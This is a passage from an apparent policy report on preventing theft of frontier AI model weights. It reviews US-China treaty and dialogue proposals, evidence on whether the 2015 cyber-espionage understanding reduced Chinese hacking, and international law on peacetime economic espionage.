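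The terms for leaving such a treaty matter too, because a state that leaves would still have any technology it had stolen. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable. If it complied, it would have little hardware left to run a stolen model.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, would make leaving easier. He proposes a five-year agreement that the parties could extend by two years. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The withdrawal clause is meant for a case in which an outsider obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members could leave in time to stay ahead.

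Finke's recommendation has no provision on theft, and theft could upset this calculation. An outsider that already had suitable chips could steal a member's weights and catch up in much less than four months, before the members' notice period ended. A shorter notice period would help, but would also make the agreement easier to abandon. Tighter security for the members' models would address the problem more directly.

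### A rule on distillation

American officials have raised distillation with Beijing, but no published text sets out a rule that both countries might accept. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) lists three items on the expected agenda for talks in September: the American allegations, joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks, and a proposal that laboratories in both countries police themselves and share data on threats.

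Since both governments accept distillation as a technique, a rule would probably have to cover how companies get access to the models. Each government could promise to act against companies on its territory that use false identities or stolen payment cards to collect a foreign model's answers. American companies would give up little, but Chinese companies would lose a cheap source of training data, so Beijing would presumably want something in return.

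China has complained about geographical restrictions in user agreements, so lawful access to American models is the obvious thing to offer it. But Triolo calls giving Chinese institutions the latest American models "politically radioactive" in Washington, even if they would use them to defend their networks, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos.

Khalid thinks the accusation would damage the talks. In July the White House's technology director accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model with know-how taken from Anthropic's Fable 5. Khalid points out that Moonshot released K3 only fifteen days after Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5, and quotes an engineer who thought this was too little time to collect the answers and train so large a model. Fable 5 had also been available for about three days in June, but that hardly changes the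 argument. However, the argument does not rebut Anthropic's wider complaint, which includes exchanges from May, before it had released Fable 5.

Khalid also cites Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, who says distillation matters less every year. Lambert reasons that if copying answers were enough, every laboratory would already be at the frontier. If he is right, a rule on distillation would protect American companies less than its supporters hope. It might still be worth having, and Beijing could accept it without admitting past wrongdoing, as it did in 2015.

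### Telling the other side about a theft

No one appears to have proposed that a government should have to tell its rival when someone steals a model. The closest proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, covers AI incidents in general. It recommends a standing forum modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. The two governments would use the forum to agree on definitions, share information, review past incidents and set up "AI-incident notification procedures". The paper's summary does not mention theft, but the governments could define an incident to include it.

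A warning would be most useful when neither government was the thief. Suppose a criminal group copied an American model that was very good at finding software flaws. Chinese banks and power companies would be in danger as well as American ones, and a prompt warning would give the Chinese companies time to prepare. In giving it, the US government would admit that an American company had failed to protect its model, and might reveal how it learned of the theft. China would take on the same obligation to warn of thefts of its own unpublished models.

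If Washington suspected Beijing of the theft, a notice would amount to an accusation, and Beijing would probably deny it. The CIA and KGB used their secret channel to clear up whether one side was behind a death, but in the known cases the service that answered had nothing to hide, unlike a state that had stolen the technology.

There is also reason to doubt that anyone would answer an alert. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They also quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who doubts that the two governments would use an alert system effectively and notes that the plans leave out private companies. That omission would be serious in a case of theft, because the company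 is likely to notice the theft first and may prefer to keep quiet.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No published account of the dialogue on AI between the United States and China, or of the proposed channel for reporting AI incidents, includes a promise not to steal models. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold the intergovernmental dialogue. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

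Trump and Xi agreed to the channel at their Washington summit a few days later. Both governments announced it on 26 September and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November and calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

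In a speech on 10 November about the American plans, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same report.

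In *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents governments should report or what either should do after an alert. Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. The theft of a dangerous model could fit that description, but no official has said it would.

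Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the trip's main achievements. In his reported remarks, he mentioned neither stolen models nor a session of the AI dialogue, and it is not publicly clear whether the November round took place. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

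Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced the plan on 30 November 2026, it listed human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but not theft. The part on disclosing incidents could cover stolen models if governments define incidents to include theft. Britain could also ask members to confirm that the ban on commercial cyber theft, which the G20 endorsed in 2015, covers model weights. That would not require a new rule.

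### Talking without signing

Some American analysts want the talks to continue but not to produce an agreement. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, gave this advice in *AI Dialogue with China* shortly before the May summit. It argues that a formal agreement hurts whichever side complies with it.

R Street expects an AI agreement to have the same problems as two earlier arms treaties, because outsiders can't measure a model's abilities as they could measure a ship's tonnage, and they can't easily tell whether a research programme is breaking the rules. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their battleships. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and then built without limits, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest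 biological weapons programmes in history.

Finke, by contrast, considers the naval treaty relatively successful. He says that if no outsider could build frontier AI, the treaty's record would be one reason to leave out a withdrawal clause altogether. He and R Street disagree partly about what to compare the treaty with. R Street looks at where the other navies stood after Japan left, but without the treaty those navies might have spent the 1920s in an expensive race.

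Both examples are about limits on what states build, and R Street's main fear is that the United States would hold back its own AI companies while China caught up. A promise not to steal would not hold them back. The United States would lose whatever its agencies could have taken from Chinese laboratories, which is much less than it would lose by halting its own research. The Soviet example is a bigger problem for such a promise, because a state can steal in secret just as it can build weapons in secret. If American companies trusted the promise and relaxed their security, they would be worse off than with no promise.

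Talking also carries risks. Semafor quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal as saying that an AI channel with China would probably "involve intellectual property theft". This is a reason for American experts to be careful about what they share, even more so in the inspections that MIRI's researchers propose than in a conversation about how to test models.

R Street accepts voluntary norms, but MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should not aim at "a binding treaty, or even shared norms". They do allow for parallel statements, in which each side announces a policy it would follow anyway. Their example is from 2024, when Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi could make similar statements about theft, since both governments already deny stealing secrets for their companies. These statements would be easy to obtain but would add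 little, because neither government would have to change anything it admits to doing.

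## Whether the 2015 understanding and the pledges that followed reduced theft

Chinese hacking of American companies fell steeply around the time of the 2015 understanding and had picked up again by 2018. But most of the fall came before Obama and Xi announced the understanding. American pressure may have caused some of it. Xi was also reorganising his armed forces, and some hackers may have become harder to detect.

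### How the pledge came about

In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant traced years of thefts from companies to Unit 61398, a People's Liberation Army unit in Shanghai. The hackers had made this easier by using the army's connection to log in to their personal Facebook and Twitter accounts, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). That year Obama's national security adviser, Thomas Donilon, publicly complained of intrusions from China "on an unprecedented scale", according to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*. Obama confronted Xi about the intrusions at a summit in California in June. The pressure eased because Snowden's leaks, which appeared at about the same time, turned public attention to American spying.

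Washington then tried harsher measures. It indicted five Chinese army hackers in May 2014, and by August 2015 officials were reportedly preparing to use a sanctions order Obama had signed that April. Segal and Laskai write that the possible targets included state-owned companies and senior Chinese officials, and that sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington. A week before Xi's visit, Obama told American executives that he was preparing measures to show the Chinese that the hacking would "put significant strains on the bilateral relationship" if it was not resolved.

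Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate, and the two sides hurriedly settled the text before the summit. Obama then held back the sanctions. Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's top cyber official, later said that it took two years of pressure to get China to negotiate and that the United States "didn't give up anything", since it could still impose sanctions if China broke its word (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). Painter's account leaves out that Xi gained a state visit without the immediate threat of sanctions.

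The two governments did not give the result equal weight. According to The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 3*, Chinese officials seldom mentioned it at home, and when they did, they called it a "consensus" and not an agreement. The article, written by Americans, takes this to mean that China thought each side could interpret the text for itself.

American and Chinese officials met in December 2015 and June 2016 to follow up. They agreed on guidelines for requesting help with cybercrime and ran practice exercises, and their hotline was working by August 2016, as Segal recounts in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. The American delegation told the Chinese at the meetings that it was watching. But neither side had the right to inspect the other's hacking units, so outsiders had to judge compliance from the break-ins that victims and security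 firms happened to find.

### CrowdStrike's seven companies

The first public evidence came on 19 October 2015, when CrowdStrike, an American security firm, announced that hackers associated with the Chinese government had tried to break into at least seven of its customers, five in technology and two in pharmaceuticals. Menn (2015) reported in *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* that the attempts began on 26 September, the day after the two presidents' announcement. CrowdStrike's software stopped them all, and no customer data left the networks. The company said its list was not exhaustive.

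CrowdStrike inferred a commercial motive from the choice of victims. emptywheel's *CloudStrike's Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn't Have Proof* (2015) objected that this did not establish commercial theft. Carr (2015), in *How "Hat-tribution" on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking*, doubted that CrowdStrike had identified the culprits correctly and thought the Chinese government might well be keeping its word. A blocked break-in is poor evidence of motive because nobody sees which files the hackers would have taken. The evidence was also very early, and even a government that meant to comply would have needed some time to get new orders to its hackers and contractors.

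### FireEye's count

FireEye, the security firm that by then owned Mandiant, published the most detailed figures in *Redline Drawn* (June 2016). It reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests, and found 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. It counted only cases where the hackers got into the network, so the figures exclude failed attempts like those on CrowdStrike's customers.

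Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that break-ins fell by 90% in two years. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports more than 70 break-ins in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016.

The timing of the fall matters more than its size, because two accounts put most of it before the pledge. MIT Technology Review puts the count at 10 a month by the beginning of September 2015, before the pledge, down from a peak of just over 70. On those figures, about nine-tenths of the fall came before the pledge. A 2017 analysis of FireEye's American cases in The Cipher Brief gives more than 60 operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, around two dozen at about the time of the pledge, and a handful afterwards. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but even on the second, roughly two-thirds of the fall came before the pledge.

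The monthly figures also include break-ins from earlier months. At 60 or more a month, new break-ins would have passed 262 in less than half a year, so FireEye must have counted each one in every month it remained active. The number could therefore fall because companies removed hackers sooner or because fewer hackers got in.

FireEye drew its data from its own customers and investigations, so it could miss intrusions that happened elsewhere or went unnoticed. Its count includes government bodies as well as companies and does not separate commercial theft from other spying. In several of the later cases, the analysts saw hackers install hidden access or collect passwords but did not see them take files. These cases include intrusions by three groups into four semiconductor and chemical firms in April and May 2016. Another group broke into an American software company in 2012, came back in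 2014 to package data on navigation projects, and returned in early 2016 to look at files on the same project. Navigation technology has both civilian and military uses, and the analysts said they could not classify such cases without knowing where the data went.

Still, FireEye had little reason to invent a decline, since it sold protection against Chinese hackers. That August, it announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, and its executives blamed the drop in Chinese activity.

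### What American officials said in 2016

Clapper, still director of national intelligence, told Congress in February 2016 that "the jury's out". He said that American agencies had seen some reduction but could not say whether China was in strict compliance. He added that security firms had found limited activity from China but had not verified that the state sponsored it or that anyone used the stolen data commercially (The Washington Times, 2016). In April the director of the NSA testified that hacking from China had declined, and in the summer the director of the CIA said his colleagues were uncovering fewer attacks. In June a senior official would not declare China fully compliant and said "we are still doing an assessment", according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*.

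These statements support FireEye's finding of a decline, and they carry some weight because intelligence agencies can watch foreign hackers directly, without relying on victims' reports. But the officials published no figures.

The FBI reported a 53% rise in economic espionage by hacking from 2014 to 2015 and linked 95% of the incidents to the Chinese government, according to The Cipher Brief's *Trust but Verify*. FireEye's count fell over the same period. If the FBI was counting cases as victims came forward, many of the thefts may have happened earlier, which would explain the difference. The FBI figure is weak evidence either way about the pledge's effect, because most or all of the period came before the pledge.

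### The return of the hackers

By 2018 several security firms thought the lull was over. Dmitri Alperovitch, CrowdStrike's co-founder, said that attacks from China had dropped by more than 90% in the months after the pledge but that the trend had reversed over the previous year. He listed law firms, insurers, manufacturers and biotechnology companies among the new targets. He gives the pledge more credit than FireEye does, because he dates the drop to after the announcement.

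The US government was slower to agree on a verdict. In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative, which was building its case for tariffs, found that the Chinese government had "conducted and supported cyber intrusions" into American companies for over a decade, as Asia Times quotes it. The finding covers many years before the pledge. Painter pointed out that the report cited only one specific case from after 2015, the indictment of three people at Boyusec, a Chinese security company. He did not think this showed a violation unless Washington could establish that the Chinese state was responsible, not just people "associated" with it.

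The Boyusec case is nonetheless one of the stronger candidates for a breach of the 2015 understanding. The company's alleged victims were Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, a maker of satellite navigation equipment, and prosecutors said the stolen Trimble technology had no military applications. Boyusec seems to have worked as a contractor for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, according to The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018). The same article found "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions since 2015 that clearly broke the understanding.

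In July the State Department said only that it was "closely monitoring" China's adherence, and James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Mitchell that most people thought the deal was holding. That month American intelligence officials reported to Congress that Chinese hackers had adapted to evade the ban. Defense One's *China Is Still Stealing America's Business Secrets, US Officials Say* (2018) concluded that the deal had "produced only a lull".

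The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, reached a firmer conclusion in September. Using published reports and interviews with officials and security companies in the United States, Germany and Australia, it judged that China was "clearly, or likely to be, in breach" of its promises to all three countries, as quoted in Segal's *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* According to SC Media, ASPI saw theft decline in the first year after the American deal and return in 2017. Officials can draw on secret evidence in interviews, but readers can't check it, and these officials' governments were in dispute with China.

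The most damaging official statement about the agreement came from Rob Joyce, a senior NSA adviser who had earlier run the agency's hacking division. On 8 November 2018 he said that China was "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement", according to The Washington Times (2018). He also said the agreement had had "a marked impact" on Chinese behaviour before it eroded over the previous year. An official who only wanted to discredit the agreement would be unlikely to add that, so his account of both the effect and its end is fairly convincing, though he cited no specific cases.

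Twelve days later, the Office of the United States Trade Representative published its evidence in *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018). The update cites security firms that had seen Chinese hackers attack companies in cloud computing, AI, robotics, rail and medical devices between mid-2017 and mid-2018. FireEye had also told reporters that dormant Chinese groups were active again.

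Other evidence in the update is weaker. In its most vivid case, Chinese intelligence officers directed hackers and insiders to steal data on a jet engine while a Chinese state-owned company was trying to develop its own, but the indictment dates that hacking from January 2010 to May 2015, before the pledge. In another case, hackers using a Chinese university's network spied on organisations connected with an Alaskan trade delegation, which a government might do to prepare for negotiations. The update also cites a survey in which 68% of the specialists who respond to break-ins named China as the source of attacks, but this measures their impressions more than actual theft.

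### Later counts

In a master's thesis, *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, the American naval officer Chua (2017) tested the record more systematically. He compared the number of attacks before and after the deal in data from FireEye and Hackmageddon, a website that compiles publicly reported attacks. He also scored incidents for severity, invasiveness and similar qualities, using the lawyer Michael Schmitt's checklist for judging whether a cyberattack amounts to a use of force. Chua concluded that the agreement played a significant role in speeding up a decline that had already begun, but was probably not a "watershed moment".

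That is a reasonable reading of the years he studied, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the pledge's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in 2015. Part of his evidence is FireEye's own count, so that part doesn't independently confirm the count. He also finished in December 2017, just as security firms were beginning to report that the hackers had returned.

ASPI has since counted cases worldwide, and its figures are much less encouraging. Priyandita and Hogeveen (2025), in *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes*, write that theft of intellectual property by hacking quadrupled between 2015 and 2023. An ASPI article in The Strategist describes the same increase as a rise in operations against private firms. The difference is important because a state can hack a telephone company to listen to a general's calls without stealing any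 business secrets. ASPI's original count, published in 2022, is based on public records, so it also rises when victims and security firms disclose more. It covers hacking by any state, not only China.

ASPI's figures on where the victims are depend less on the total. Southeast Asia's share of reported cases grew from 3.6% in 2014 to 15.4% in 2020, according to T20 India's *Combatting the Threat of Cyber-Enabled IP Theft*. Better detection in the region might account for part of this growth. But even if the pledge protected American companies for a while, hackers seem to have increasingly targeted companies in countries with weaker defences.

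### Why the hacking fell and came back

Xi's changes to the armed forces are probably the best explanation for the early decline. Army hackers often worked for private clients on the side, and some of the groups that attacked American companies also attacked Chinese ones. The 2014 indictment alleges that a state-owned company "hired" Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. Xi had campaigned against corruption since taking power, and in January 2015 investigators opened cases against 16 senior officers, which would have given any officer selling stolen designs good reason to stop. Lewis told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping its promise because its leaders wanted a more modern and less corrupt army.

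The moonlighting explanation fits where the decline occurred. FireEye saw break-ins fall in the United States and in 25 other countries, most of which had no promise from China at the time. An officer who gave up moonlighting would presumably stop stealing from German and Japanese companies as well as American ones, whereas a promise to Obama would not have had that effect.

The timing fits less well, because the formal reorganisation, which put military hackers under a new Strategic Support Force, dates from 31 December 2015, about eighteen months after the decline began. The anti-corruption campaign started early enough to have contributed, but the decline also began just after the United States indicted the five officers. FireEye's figures can't show whether army hackers were more afraid of Xi's investigators or of American prosecutors, or whether Xi cracked down partly because the Americans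 had embarrassed him.

Better concealment is a weaker explanation for the early fall. If the hackers had learned to hide, their methods should have changed, but FireEye told CyberScoop that the hackers' tools, servers and habits were the same after September 2015. It said they had moved from American targets to political and military ones in other countries. FireEye could compare methods only for groups it could still track. The Russian security firm Kaspersky also reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016, so these hackers were still easy to see.

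Concealment probably mattered more later. By 2018 Chinese hackers were using generic tools that leave few distinctive traces. A group called APT10 had also broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, which gave it a way into the networks of potentially thousands of clients. American prosecutors later said the campaign began in 2014, so it was under way while FireEye's count was falling. One such break-in can yield more than dozens of ordinary ones, so the number of attacks can fall while the amount stolen rises. For this reason, Segal argues that the right measure is the damage to American economic interests, but nobody has published reliable figures for that damage over time.

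One of the two explanations Segal and Laskai offer for the return is that Beijing never meant to give up commercial spying and "just intended to stop getting caught". In this account, it moved the work from noisy army units to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security, and the numbers dipped while the new teams set up. The ministry's suspected links to Boyusec and APT10 support this explanation.

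The second explanation is that China complied until relations soured, then decided it had little left to gain. The tariffs can't have started the return of theft, because security firms were seeing it in 2017 and the first tariffs took effect in July 2018. But the Trump administration had opened its trade investigation in August 2017, and had other quarrels with Beijing by then. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, adds that Xi may have regarded the promise as a personal one to Obama that lapsed when Trump took office. This is hard to reconcile with the two governments' statement after talks in Washington in October 2017 that they would keep implementing the 2015 consensus, including its clause on theft.

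Chinese hackers may also have moved to targets that the pledge does not protect. Two of the break-ins that FireEye described from late 2015 and 2016 involved technology or projects for the US military. CrowdStrike's *An End to "Smash-and-Grab" and a Move to More Targeted Approaches* reports that in late 2017 Chinese hackers chose organisations with close ties to Western governments, including a think tank with a military research project. Some large Asian conglomerates make both consumer goods and weapons, so someone who hacks them could be after commercial or military information. This would help explain why officials could be sure that hacking had resumed but struggle to point to clear violations.

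The pledge itself probably had a small effect that lasted a year or two. The Cipher Brief's contributors concluded that it "locked in a trend" and that China had agreed to give up operations it no longer wanted. That seems about right for the first year, though Joyce's testimony suggests the effect may have been somewhat larger. But a promise that mainly confirms what a government already intends to do gives little protection once its intentions change.

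### The pledges that copied it

Britain obtained a similar promise from China in October 2015, a month after the United States. In November, G20 leaders meeting in Antalya affirmed that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. ICT stands for information and communications technology. Burke says the wording about intent deliberately follows the American text, and doubts that the G20 would have agreed to it without the deal between the United States and China. According to JD Supra, the G20 statement was the first time that countries such as China and Russia accepted a distinction between hacking for intelligence and hacking for commercial gain.

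The G20's version differs slightly from the American one. It omits "knowingly", so a government would find it harder to excuse itself by saying it did not know what its contractors were doing. But it says what countries "should" do, whereas Obama and Xi said what their governments would do. It also leaves out Iran and North Korea, which are not G20 members and which Clapper accused in February 2015 of hacking private companies, as the Lowy Institute noted.

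China made separate commitments to Germany in June 2016, Australia in April 2017 and Canada in June 2017. Each follows the American distinction and concerns theft by hacking for commercial advantage.

China's record after these pledges is poor in the cases that anyone has examined. Besides ASPI's findings on Germany and Australia, *Surge in China theft of Australia company secrets* (2018) describes an investigation by Australian news organisations that reported a sharp rise that year in Chinese attempts to steal Australian companies' secrets and blamed the Ministry of State Security. The reported rise came within two years of the Australian pledge. In December 2018 the British government attributed APT10's campaign to the same ministry and said it went against China's commitments to Britain and the G20.

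The G20 did little to follow up. Another Lowy Institute article suggested that a body such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, could report regularly on commercial hacking by states, so that leaders would have to respond. The Jakarta Post's *G20 needs to talk about economic espionage again* (2022) urged Indonesia, which held the G20 presidency that year, to have the group reaffirm the rule. According to Priyandita and Hogeveen, Indonesia left the subject off the agenda, as did India and Brazil during their later presidencies. They add that no government of an emerging economy has spoken up about the threat hacking poses to innovation, though companies in those countries are increasingly the victims.

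The United States and China last clearly renewed the 2015 understanding in the October 2017 statement. Published accounts of Trump's three meetings with Xi in 2026 do not mention another renewal.

### Evidence that would settle it

Chinese records would be the most direct evidence. A mid-2014 order for army units to stop working for companies would show that the decline began with Xi's reforms, while a similar order from September 2015 would suggest that the pledge played a larger part. An order reassigning the same targets to the Ministry of State Security would suggest that Beijing never meant to comply. Such records occasionally become public. In February 2024, someone leaked internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for the police and intelligence services, but those files mostly concern later years.

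Investigators could also recount old break-ins by the year they began, since companies sometimes discover an intruder years after it arrived and can often date its first entry. If Chinese hackers were hiding between 2015 and 2017, the number of known cases from those years should keep growing as victims find them, and faster than for earlier years. The number should stay low if the hackers had held back. APT10's campaign is one piece of evidence for hiding, but only a systematic recount would show whether that campaign was typical.

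The dates of the pledges could also help show whether they reduced theft. China made its pledges to the United States, Britain, Germany, Australia and Canada at different times over nearly two years. If the pledges changed behaviour, commercial hacking should have fallen in each country soon after it received one, compared with similar countries that had none. If army reform was the cause, hacking should have fallen everywhere at about the same time. FireEye had customers in all five countries, but its report gives only the total for victims outside the United States, and 80 break-ins across 25 countries may be too few to show a pattern.

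None of this would establish a breach unless investigators also learned who used the stolen information. In the jet engine case, American prosecutors could point to a Chinese state-owned company that wanted a similar engine. That establishes a motive, but investigators would still have to find the stolen data in the company's designs.

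## Whether international law forbids peacetime spying on companies

The 2015 understanding is a political commitment, so breaking it gives the victim no legal claim unless the theft also breaks a treaty or customary law (rules that states generally follow and believe they must follow). Neither forbids spying on companies as such, but lawyers disagree about whether a government that hacks into a company's servers abroad breaks older, more general rules about territory and interference.

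Whether the theft is unlawful affects how the victim's government may respond. The government can always expel diplomats or impose ordinary sanctions, which are unfriendly but lawful. If the theft is unlawful, it can also demand compensation and take countermeasures, acts that would otherwise break its own obligations. For example, it might refuse the other state's airlines landing rights that a treaty guarantees them. Catherine Lotrionte, a former CIA lawyer, says in the Strauss Center's *A Conversation on Economic Espionage with Catherine Lotrionte* (2021) that countermeasures can't involve force and that their purpose is to make the offender comply.

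### Three readings of a gap

No treaty bans peacetime espionage. Most states punish foreign spies under their own criminal law, but an American court can imprison a Chinese hacker without deciding whether China broke any duty to the United States. Trade treaties mainly require each government to protect trade secrets on its own territory.

Some lawyers conclude that states may spy because nothing prohibits it. They rely on the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which an international court let Turkey prosecute a French ship's officer after a collision on the high seas because no rule stopped it from doing so. On this reading, a government may steal model weights. Russell Buchan (2016) notes in *The International Legal Regulation of State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage* that a later judge called the principle an "old, tired view of international law". The court also wrote in *Lotus* that a state may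 not exercise its power "in any form" on another's territory, so lawyers who think hacking is illegal cite the judgment too.

Other lawyers judge spying by how the spy gets the information. For instance, spying on an embassy's computers is unlawful because a treaty makes diplomatic premises inviolable. A company's data centre has no such status, so on this view stealing model weights is unlawful only if it breaks a more general rule.

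A third view is that international law does not address spying, which makes it neither lawful nor unlawful. For a company whose secrets were stolen, this differs little from permission, because its government still has no claim. Buchan rejects this view in Völkerrechtsblog's *Eye on the Spy* (2021), arguing that general rules apply to spies as they do to everyone else. He seems to be right, since a spy plane that enters foreign airspace without permission breaks the law even though no treaty on spying mentions reconnaissance aircraft.

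### Rule 32 of the Tallinn Manual

The Tallinn Manual is the best-known attempt to apply existing law to hacking. A group of lawyers wrote the non-binding manual at the invitation of the CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, and published the second edition in 2017. Under Rule 32, peacetime cyber espionage "does not per se violate international law", but the method used might.

According to CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, most of the experts thought that an operation that breaks some other rule is still unlawful even if its purpose is spying. A minority thought that spying excuses some operations that would otherwise be illegal.

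The manual also draws no legal distinction between economic espionage and other kinds. The American distinction between spying for the state and spying for companies therefore has no basis in general international law. If hackers use the same method, copying a battery design for a carmaker is as lawful or unlawful as copying a fighter jet design for an air force.

### Territorial sovereignty

A state has exclusive authority over its territory, including the computers there, whoever owns them. If Chinese intelligence copied an American company's model weights from a server in Virginia, the United States could complain on its own behalf. The dispute is over whether getting into the server is enough to violate that authority.

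Most of the Tallinn Manual experts thought that a remote operation must at least impair the working of a computer or network to violate a state's sovereignty. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place and the server running, so the theft would not meet their test.

Buchan thinks that entering a computer system in another state without permission is enough to violate that state's sovereignty. He relies on the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that Britain violated Albania's sovereignty by sending warships into its waters to collect evidence of minelaying. Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, adds the example of the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023. American officials called the flight a clear violation of sovereignty without claiming that it had damaged anything. On this view, an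 operation to steal model weights is unlawful as soon as the hackers get in.

Unlike a ship or balloon, a hacker sends only signals across a border, as ordinary internet traffic does all the time. A rule against forced entry would still not outlaw ordinary traffic, because that traffic goes where a server's owner lets it go, while a hacker gets past the owner's defences.

Terry also argues that the spying state exercises governmental power abroad, because the local police would often need a court order to obtain the same data. This argument is less convincing, because a criminal could copy the weights in the same way without exercising governmental power.

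Michael Schmitt, who edited the manual, has suggested a compromise. After Russian hackers gained hidden access to the networks of SolarWinds' customers, he argued that the need to repair those networks might count as damage. An AI company that found intruders might have to halt a training run and rebuild part of its network. Buchan objects that almost every hack leaves something to repair, so Schmitt's approach would prohibit nearly all of them. It would also make the legality of a theft depend partly on how thoroughly the victim cleaned up.

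Even Buchan's broader rule protects the country where the server is, which may not be the company's own. If hackers copied an American model from a data centre in Ireland, Ireland would have the sovereignty claim. Whether a theft violates sovereignty also depends on the method, even if the company loses the same file. An intelligence officer who secretly entered the United States and copied the weights onto a portable drive would violate US sovereignty on almost any view.

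Britain disputes the basis of all these claims. In 2018 its attorney general argued that sovereignty is only a principle behind other rules and not itself a rule that a state can break. France, Germany and Canada have explicitly rejected this view. If Britain is right, a remote theft of model weights could be unlawful only as a prohibited intervention.

### Non-intervention and coercion

The International Court of Justice set out the usual test for intervention in 1986, when it ruled on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. An intervention is prohibited if it uses coercion to influence a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy.

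Secretly copying a company's weights would fail this test, because the company's model is not a government decision and a government that does not know about the theft is under no pressure to change anything. If China then threatened to publish the weights unless Washington relaxed its limits on chip exports, the threat would probably be a prohibited intervention, even if the theft was not, because China would be trying to force a change in American policy.

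Buchan argues that the court's definition of coercion is incomplete because the Nicaragua case was mainly about armed force. He would extend it to anything that seriously undermines a state's authority, which would cover systematically reading a head of state's messages but not a single look at a junior official's harmless email. He acknowledges a near consensus among scholars for the narrower definition. His test would also do little for AI companies, because it protects information that belongs to a state. He concedes that the argument is harder to make even for a government's own commercial dealings. A private company's training code is even further from what he has in mind.

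Lotrionte argues that massive theft of companies' intellectual property is coercive if it effectively blocks a country from competing in global markets. A single theft of model weights would hardly do that, because the owner keeps the model and will probably soon have a better one. A long campaign might erase much of American AI companies' lead, but it would not force the US government to decide anything, and a better competitor could lawfully do the same damage. Lotrionte accepts that others disagree about whether such theft is coercive.

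The American law professor David Fidler (2013) is much more sceptical. In *Economic Cyber Espionage and International Law*, he says he thinks states have practised and tolerated spying for so long that appeals to sovereignty and non-intervention "are not serious claims". He points out that the Obama administration's 2013 strategy against trade secret theft did not call economic espionage a violation of international law.

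Buchan replies that states can create an exception to a rule only by acting openly and claiming a right to do so. Spies work in secret, and governments usually deny their spying. After Snowden's leaks, Obama defended the NSA on grounds of national security but did not claim that international law permitted its spying. Buchan has the better legal argument, but Fidler describes more accurately how governments behave. When the United States spoke about Chinese hacking in 2013, it did not call the hacking illegal, though it had strong reasons to.

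### *Timor-Leste v. Australia*

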